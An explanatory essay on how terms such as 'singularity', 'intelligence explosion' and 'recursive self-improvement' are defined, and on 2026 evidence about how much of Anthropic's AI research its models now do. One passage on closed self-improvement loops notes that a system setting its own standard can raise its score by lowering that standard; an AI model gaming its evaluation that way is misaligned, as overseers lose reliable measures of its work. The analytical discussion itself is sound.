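# How terms such as "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" shape the debate about AI timelines

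## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The better ones give probabilities over years, say a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, instead of a single date. Much of the debate about these forecasts uses a few dramatic terms, such as "singularity", "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" and "takeoff". Mathematicians, a science-fiction writer, economists and AI researchers brought these terms into use over about seventy years and did not all mean the same things by them.

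A forecast also needs a defined event. "AI will arrive by 2040" cannot turn out wrong unless someone specifies what counts as arrival. If one person says 2035 and another says 2060, they may disagree about the future, or they may expect the same future but be dating different events in it. Even when the event is defined, the way the question is asked can affect the answer. Elicitation is the procedure for getting a forecast from a person, including the wording and format of the question. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same thing in different words or formats. A change counts as a framing effect only if both descriptions refer to the same thing, so the terms have to be defined first.

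### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example because a quantity becomes infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in his obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The American Mathematical Society published his draft the next year as *John von Neumann 1903-1957*.

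This is Ulam's summary of a conversation, written after von Neumann's death, though later writers tend to treat it as von Neumann's own phrase. The summary doesn't make clear which of them supplied the word "singularity", and it doesn't mention machines that design machines. The sentence before it is about von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. In mathematics, a function approaches no limit near an essential singularity, not even infinity. Ulam may have used "essential" only out of a mathematician's habit, but if he meant it literally, his image was closer to a breakdown of prediction than to infinite speed.

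The idea of machines improving machines has a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 on thinking machines soon outstripping human powers, and reports that the British statistician I. J. Good described machines improving machines in 1959. Good named the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

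Good argued that if a machine far more intelligent than humans existed, a runaway increase in machine intelligence would follow. His argument doesn't establish how long the runaway would take or when the first such machine would be built. Good separately predicted that someone would probably build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't weaken the argument, because the prediction didn't follow from it.

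Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two lines of thought in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the word "singularity" famous. He argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, which would drive progress much faster, partly by making still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas for Vinge the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intellect. Later in the essay, when he considered how the Singularity might fail to come, he described its essence as the "intellectual runaway" instead. Some of the confusion about the word is already present here, because these are two different ideas.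 A machine could surpass every human being and still be unable to build anything better than itself.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window he based mainly on the steady trend in computer hardware. This is not quite an AI timeline, because he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI from nothing. Modern forecasts for machine intelligence cover only one of these routes, so they are not directly comparable with his window, which is for whichever route succeeds first.

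He also described what people would see if the Singularity were not going to happen, so events could at least contradict his claim. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. The world would get some very powerful computers and a golden age, but then progress would end.

### Seed AI, self-improvement and takeoff

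Neither Good nor Vinge spent long on how a machine would improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, focused on that question. In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he posted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) listed "The Art of Seed AIs" as an alternative title, and in a message of November 1999 he said that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it that month as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to invent nanotechnology. Because hardware could stop the process, his definition did not imply endless growth. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) treats the Singularity as the goal and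 seed AI as the way to reach it.

The exact phrase "recursive self-improvement", often shortened to RSI, is harder to date, but Yudkowsky was using it by 2002. It appears in the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), the manuscript of a chapter printed in 2007. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a chronological collection of quotations, attributes the phrase to the printed chapter and so dates it too late. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits the term to Yudkowsky in 2001. In June of that year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "recursive self-enhancement" for the same idea.

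"Recursive self-improvement" has come to cover much more than a program editing its own code. Ord uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work and when the AI helps to build an entirely new system. Others reserve it for an AI that develops its successor with no human help.

*Creating Friendly AI* also uses "takeoff", in a table of assumptions. A slow takeoff takes months or years to reach "transhumanity", and a hard takeoff takes weeks or hours to reach superintelligence. Because the endpoints differ, the gap between the two is hard to measure. Yudkowsky pointed out that a slow takeoff is the conservative assumption for a futurist, but that an engineer who wants a safe design is being conservative by assuming a fast one, just as a bridge builder plans for more trucks than anyone expects. A reader who sees "hard takeoff" in a safety document therefore cannot tell from the phrase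 alone whether the writer is forecasting or leaving a safety margin, though Yudkowsky said he was doing both.

By 2018 the contrast had shifted. In the definition that Cunningham quotes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a fast takeoff looks like a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one looks like a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. Christiano also gave a numerical test for telling them apart, based on world output. Even his slow takeoff involves growth far faster than today's.

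Most of the public met "singularity" through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised the term, according to *The singularity is here, again* (Axios, 2023). Kurzweil extrapolates the growth of information technology and puts the date at 2045. The Axios article is a fair sample of ordinary usage. It describes the singularity as the point at which AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind, though these two conditions need not arrive together. It reports predicted dates from 2000 to 2045. Some of that 45-year spread may be real disagreement about timing, but Axios does not group the predictions by the event each person had in mind.

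Economists gave "singularity" another meaning. Robin Hanson's 2008 definition, also in Cunningham, is an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, in which a world economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in somewhere between a week and a month. Doubling every month multiplies output by 4,096 in a year, which is very fast but still finite. Hanson's definition also makes a numerical forecast about the period for which Vinge thought present models would be useless.

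Researchers who model AI progress with equations have returned to the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Ord uses it to mean a vertical asymptote, a moment at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. He is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. They expect the model to stop fitting the world before then.

### Three schools and their dates

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that these ideas were being mixed into a "Singularity paste" and divided them into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim, and argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He was hardly neutral, since he listed himself with Good as an advocate of the intelligence explosion, but the division has lasted. It is useful for discussing timelines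 because each school offers a different kind of reason for expecting a date, or no reason at all, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who expect as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes will expect too little. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will cross a given threshold. They get the date by extending the curve, so the date changes if progress departs from it.

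Vinge's event horizon school holds that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The comparison proves a little less than it seems to, since someone who cannot guess a single one of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. The event horizon idea concerns how predictable the future is after superhuman intelligence arrives and provides no basis for dating the arrival, so Vinge had to get his range of 2005 to 2030 from the hardware trend, which is an argument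 from accelerating change.

The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The loop need not involve AI, and Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces designing the next generation of interfaces. In the strong claim, the loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then happen at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and reach superintelligence before hitting physical limits. For a forecaster, the idea concerns the time between a machine that can improve machines and one far more intelligent than humans. It leaves the starting date open, so someone could accept all of it and still think the start is two centuries away.

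The strong claims contradict each other when combined. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and also the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then be far beyond what Moore's law predicts.

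If chip progress slowed next year, anyone who reads dates off the curve should move their predictions later. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion might also expect it to start later, or might not care much, if better programs could start the self-improvement loop on existing chips. Two people who both say "singularity by 2045" can therefore have different reasons for the date, and evidence that should change one person's forecast may not affect the other's.

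Yudkowsky was more critical of other meanings. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had once defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it begins to slow. He objected that this definition contains no argument. That is a fair criticism of a theory of history, but a forecaster may find a bare definition more useful than an argument that doesn't specify what to look for. However, nobody could recognise the Extropians' Singularity until it had passed. Yudkowsky also mocked a "fourth meaning", apocalyptism, the vague impression that some nerds expect something enormous to happen.

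Yudkowsky is only partly right that the event horizon is the original meaning of "singularity" and that Vinge coined the word. Both claims hold for the version built on superhuman intelligence, but Ulam's sentence, which is 35 years older than Vinge's essay, already ties accelerating technology to a break in human affairs.

### Mechanism, outcome, speed, limit on prediction

The three schools sort arguments, but sorting the terms by what they refer to is more helpful for reading a forecast. A term can refer to a mechanism (how change comes about), an outcome (a state of the world), a speed (how quickly one state gives way to another) or a limit on prediction (what people can't know in advance). Forecasters can put a date on any of these, but the dates mark different events.

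| Term | Kind of thing | What a date for it would mark |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI (Yudkowsky) | A system built to run a mechanism | The first program able to redesign itself repeatedly |
| Recursive self-improvement | Mechanism | AI contributing to better AI, which contributes in turn |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Outcome, with its mechanism built in | Machines leaving human intelligence far behind by designing better machines |
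| Takeoff | Speed | The passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it |
| Singularity (Ulam) | Limit on the continuation of human affairs as people know them | A break in history, from accelerating technology in general |
| Singularity (Vinge) | Outcome and limit on prediction | The arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes |
| Singularity (Hanson) | Speed | A world economy that doubles within weeks |
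| Singularity (mathematics) | Speed, inside a model | The moment at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite |

Limits on prediction fit awkwardly in such a table because, unlike the existence of a machine, they depend partly on who is predicting, what that person wants to know and how good they are at predicting. Two honest observers could therefore put the same Singularity in different years.

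Terms also shift from one kind to another. Good treats machines designing machines as essential to an intelligence explosion. The AI Impacts *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from a research group that surveys AI experts, defines an intelligence explosion as a hypothetical event in which an AI rapidly goes from a relatively modest level to a superhuman one, "usually imagined" to result from recursive self-improvement. This definition no longer requires the mechanism.

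### Self-improvement that fizzles out

Suppose an AI system redesigns the software of its successor and makes it 20% better at AI research. That successor makes the next system 5% better, which in turn makes its own successor 1% better, and then the gains stop. The total improvement is about 27%. Ord would call this recursive self-improvement, since he explicitly includes cases in which the gains "quickly fizzle out". But it is not an intelligence explosion, nobody would call it a takeoff, and none of the singularities in the table has occurred.

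Such a result is logically possible. Hall (2007) pointed out that even if humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either of them can improve itself without limit. Parents, for example, produce human-level minds without learning how to produce more intelligent ones. The philosopher David Chalmers defined a condition for an intelligence explosion for a similar reason. According to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), he expected one if people create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

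Yudkowsky's chain reaction has the same gap, because the reaction dies out if each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement. In a mailing-list message of February 2002, he also warned that one could not safely assume even exponential growth at the beginning of the process. So a forecaster who expects recursive self-improvement by 2028 and a sceptic who expects no intelligence explosion this century may both be right. Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism and an intelligence explosion is a possible outcome of it, and the claim that one will lead to the other needs its own evidence.

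### Fast change without self-improvement

Now suppose that human researchers do all the research without AI's help, while investors pay for an enormous increase in computing power. Within two years, the best systems go from useful assistants to surpassing every human expert. This is a slow takeoff by the time limits Yudkowsky gave in 2001, because it takes years rather than weeks, however fast it would seem to the people living through it. It involves no recursive self-improvement, and it isn't Good's intelligence explosion because no machine designed a better machine. It does fit the AI Impacts glossary's literal definition of an intelligence explosion. Vinge gave two accounts of the essence of the Singularity, and this scenario meets the one based on superhuman intelligence but not the one based on an intellectual runaway. We could apply Hanson's version, and Christiano's numerical test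 of takeoff speed, only once the economic statistics were available.

Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to promote the idea of recursive self-improvement, came to think that humans improving AI in the ordinary way might make large enough jumps to reach the same point first. Christiano, by contrast, has called an intelligence explosion very likely while predicting a slow takeoff.

Computing power comes from chips, and AI could take over the work of designing and manufacturing them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software intelligence explosion, which better programs alone can drive, from an "AI-technology" one, which also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" one, which needs AI to improve chip production too. By this distinction, a growing supply of chips is an outside input when investors order more of them, and part of the feedback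 loop when AI designs the chips or improves the factories. Total computing power might grow the same way in both cases, so to tell them apart, observers would have to find out whether people or AI did the work.

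## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and has it begun?

In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published detailed figures on how much of its research and programming is done by AI. People still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun. Their answers range from "years ago" to "not yet, and perhaps never with this technology", depending mostly on what they mean by RSI.

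Two economists sorted the definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that people agree only that RSI involves feedback from the abilities of AI models to the making of better models. Some people count any such feedback, some count it only if it makes growth faster than exponential, and some count it only if AI does the whole job without people. The two economists and their co-authors decided not to use RSI as a technical term. The note's list leaves out an older definition, in which a system rewrites its own workings.

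### Four readings

The loosest reading counts any feedback from AI to AI development. METR's note attributes it to Elon Musk and to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, among others. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of RSI has been going on for a while, because people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. This reading is easy to apply, but it is so broad that it would include an AI autocomplete tool that saved one programmer at an AI company ten minutes a week.

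At the other extreme, Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* reserves the term for an AI that rewrites the cognitive algorithm it is running on, which he takes to be what Yudkowsky meant in 2008. Today's models can't do this in any useful way. Their abilities come from billions of numerical weights set during training, and running on those weights doesn't enable a model to explain how they work. A model might identify that its working memory is too small for research and still be unable to work out how to enlarge it. Lermen expects that if such models took over AI research, they would mostly curate data, tune parameters and improve training environments, much as human researchers do.

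Lermen thinks the difference matters because Yudkowsky concluded that RSI in the narrow sense would almost certainly lead to a fast takeoff, and that conclusion doesn't carry over to AI that treats the models it works on as black boxes. He still expects automated research to speed up AI development a lot. But his argument seems to depend more on understanding than on the "self" in self-improvement. An AI that fully understood how its successor worked could improve it just as quickly and reliably, without touching its own code. The narrow reading is the older meaning of the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but Good had already described machines that design other machines in 1965, and those would fail Lermen's test.

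In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define RSI in terms of an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they add, "We are not there yet." The successor can be an entirely new model, so the system needn't modify itself or understand its own weights.

This definition is unclear about whether RSI begins when a system can build its successor alone or when a company lets it do so. It is also unclear about whether a single successor is enough. Either ambiguity could move a forecast by years. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described autonomous RSI to the Associated Press as AI designing the next version, then the next, and so on. If the first successor were no better at designing AI, there would be very little recursion.

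On the remaining reading, which METR's note attributes to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, RSI occurs when feedback from AI is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If a model's ability, on some scale, doubles every twelve months, its growth is exponential, however large the gain after ten years. If it doubles in twelve months, then in nine, then in six, its growth is faster than exponential.

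Autonomy and strength can occur separately. An AI might do all the work itself while the gains still dwindled, which would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. Or people might keep choosing every research direction while better AI tools shortened each cycle by more than the last. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but this would meet only Lambert's definition.

### "Easy", "hard", "prosaic" and "maximalist"

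Several writers have tried to resolve the ambiguity by adding an adjective. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, distinguishes two meanings. In "easy RSI", AI becomes good enough at research to replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In "hard RSI", an AI changes its own design, not just the values of its weights, while keeping its memories and goals. When a commenter asked how a new version of an AI differs from a successor, the author replied that GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy RSI, while GPT-5 turning itself into something else without losing any of the information in its weights would be hard RSI.

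Hard RSI is close to Lermen's reading but a little stricter. An AI that edited its own weights with full understanding of what they did might meet his definition but not the LessWrong one. Easy RSI is close to Favaro and Clark's reading. It is easy only by comparison, since nobody has done it yet.

Clark uses different labels in his newsletter, which Cunningham quotes. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of the AI labs begins to show a compounding speed-up. Prosaic RSI requires more than just some feedback, because the gains have to build on one another, but the labs can still rely on people.

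AI that builds its successor without human help counts as the easy version of recursive self-improvement (RSI) on LessWrong and the maximalist version for Clark. If one expert predicted "only the easy kind" of RSI and another predicted "the maximalist kind", a reader would reasonably conclude that they disagreed, even if both meant this.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post saw RSI as a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes most of the code used to improve it, and some people call this an early, partial form of RSI. The commenter asked how little humans must be involved before it fully counts. A continuum has no natural cutoff, so anyone who wants to give RSI a start date has to choose a threshold.

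Anthropic seems to have changed what it meant by "recursive self-improvement" within a month. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the company reported signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and development, "a process known as recursive self-improvement". The quoted words may be the journalists' own. In June, Favaro and Clark used the same term for something that had not yet happened. A reader who followed both could mistake the change in definition for a retraction of Anthropic's earlier claim.

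### What researchers build under this name

The research literature has a similar problem on a larger scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 preprints from 2024 to 2026 and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" were used for work with very different ambitions. Both a model that fixes a mistake in its draft and an agent that rewrites its own program are called "self-improving". The survey therefore classified the work along two axes.

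They first classify the papers by what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during use, such as a model that criticises and revises its own answers, or an agent that edits the tools and instructions around it. In another 340 papers, models train on data or rewards that they generated themselves. Another 318 concern the evaluator, meaning whatever is used to judge which results are better. Only 139, about 11%, concern AI that does AI research, which is probably what most people outside the field imagine recursive self-improvement to be. The remaining 60 are about theory, limits and safety.

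The other axis is how closed the loop is. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic check such as a test suite evaluates the changes, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all the papers have a human on the loop and study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" RSI for closed loops in which the system also changes the standard or the mechanism by which it improves. The distinction is sensible, because a system that sets its own standard can raise its score by lowering the standard. But it also adds another definition of RSI. An AI that built its successor alone, but against a fixed set of tests,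 would meet Favaro and Clark's definition without being open-ended.

The survey covers only a sample of papers, one person classified them, and roughly one in seven of the 379 papers from a second search is only loosely relevant. A more serious limitation for this question is that AI companies choose what to publish, so they may have closed loops even though few appear in public papers.

Some papers also use the term for work that their own framework would exclude. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, has "recursive self-improvement" in its title. It adopts the distinction between bounded self-improvement and open-ended RSI and places its system on the bounded side, with people controlling what goes into production. Counting papers with "RSI" in the title would therefore be a poor way to find out how close anyone is to an AI that builds its successor.

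More autonomy isn't always progress, either. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make their answers worse. Researchers responded by tying the self-improvement loop to external checks, such as running the code or consulting a solver, trading some autonomy for reliability. Self-improvement has gone furthest on tasks where someone has already defined success. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed check their results against a closed target that a machine can verify.

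### How much of AI development does AI do?

The best-known figure, from Favaro and Clark, is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that count included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

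However, the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much of the work it does. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark suspected that this was somewhat high too.

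They also report results on research tasks. Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speed-up on this test does not imply a similar one in real training.

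In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

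Choosing what to do is the part of research that Claude does worst. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to suggest a next step instead. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the model chooses as well as researchers do, because the human had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

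Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did at least large chunks under close direction in more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

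Here, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises (level AL4), whereas a person who leads research usually decides what to study. For AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI would have to find the problem itself, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution and put it into use. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude is a quarter of the way to full autonomy. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

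### Is AI progress speeding up as a result?

None of these figures shows how fast the models are improving. The main evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from November 2026. METR spent about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't fully check METR's conclusions.

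The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of what models can do. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

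That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

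METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80% by Bot Mutiny's account, though it was very uncertain and thought other causes played a large role in late 2025. On the simplest arithmetic, if the rate went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would now be about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic staff told METR's researchers that the help came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

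Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such self-reports tend to run high, but even accurate ones could be consistent with progress only doubling in speed. If half the time needed to improve a model goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run, making only the staff work twelve times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of just 1.85. Favaro and Clark make the same general point with Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, human review of code had already become a bottleneck.

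A small randomised trial gives some independent support for gains on well-defined work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot on one task, and it did not compare either model with working without AI.

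OpenAI has given less detail. In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated "researcher" is March 2028. According to the Associated Press, the company also said it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", so by its own account OpenAI has not reached full RSI either.

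### One set of facts, six verdicts

The table applies each reading to the same facts: Claude's 80% share of merged code, the 26% of research and development that it leads, METR's factor of two, and OpenAI's statement that full RSI is still to come.

| Reading of RSI | What would have to be true | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback (Karpathy, Musk, Thickstun) | AI helps to make better AI | Yes, years ago |
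| "Prosaic" (Clark) | The labs' productivity shows a compounding speed-up | Probably, at Anthropic |
| Strong feedback (Lambert) | Feedback makes growth faster than exponential | Possible, but not shown |
| Full autonomy (Favaro and Clark; "maximalist"; "easy") | AI can design and develop its successor without people | No |
| Open-ended (Chen and colleagues) | A closed loop also changes its own standards | No public sign of it at the labs |
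| Self-rewriting (Lermen; roughly "hard") | An AI understands and rewrites its own cognitive algorithm | No |

If any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement, the 2026 figures aren't needed to show that it has begun, because AI writing 5% of code would have been enough. Under a definition that requires autonomy, the most relevant figure is the zero at AL5, not the 26%.

Lambert's reading is the hardest to judge. METR compared two periods and found a higher rate in the later one. If each point on the index represents an equal percentage gain in some underlying ability, a steeper climb means growth was faster than exponential across the change. But this could be a single step from one exponential to a steeper one, whereas strong feedback should make the rate keep rising. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, but was not confident of this.

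Favaro and Clark also see acceleration in the length of task AI can complete reliably, which they say now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. Taken alone, the three Claude models they use to illustrate the trend suggest that growth slowed. In the year from March 2024, the length rose from four minutes to about an hour and a half, doubling every 2.7 months. Over the following year it reached twelve hours, doubling every four months. Three models from one company are too few to overturn a trend fitted to many, but whether growth appears to be speeding up can depend heavily on which models are included.

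The figures are nearly irrelevant if recursive self-improvement means a system rewriting itself. Claude could write every line of Anthropic's code without understanding any of its own weights. The closest example in the literature is an agent that edits its harness, the program of tools, memory and instructions around the model. Such an agent rewrites part of itself but leaves the model unchanged.

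### "It has begun" and "it is years away"

Two researchers who believe the same things about AI can still give opposite answers when a journalist asks whether RSI has begun. Both might accept the figures above and expect AI to first build a successor without human help in 2029. If one uses RSI for any feedback and the other uses it only for full autonomy, the first will say that it has begun and the second that it is years away. Both would be right, and no new evidence about AI could bring them closer together, because they differ only in how they use the term.

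Musk's remarks in March 2026 could support either answer to whether recursive self-improvement has begun. He said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but also that the process was not yet fully automated. He said full automation might come by the end of the year, "but not later" than 2027.

Fixing the definition doesn't remove all the disagreement. Clark gave a probability of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, Axios reported. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Both are forecasting roughly the same thing, AI development without people, so much of the gap between them is probably a real disagreement about the future. They could narrow it by watching whether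 any of Anthropic's work reaches AL5, and whether models get better at choosing problems in cases where the human researcher had already chosen well.

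## When would self-improvement lead to runaway growth?

If each AI system builds the next, progress might speed up without limit, continue at a steady pace, or stall after a few rounds. The case for an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round adds.

### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spelled out a step that Good skipped. If people built the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can therefore build one more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and to every machine after that.

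Chalmers then set out the argument so that critics would have to say which part they reject. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
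3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision by people or the machines not to build the next system. He thought such a decision was the most likely obstacle. Someone can accept the argument without expecting human-level AI soon. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

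The explosion comes from the third premise. Chalmers calls the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator δ. He argues that each system will create another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, and that enough of these steps add up to AI++. This works only if the steps don't shrink, so he needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

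In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every system would be more intelligent than its creator, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, or if more intelligent systems aren't always better designers.

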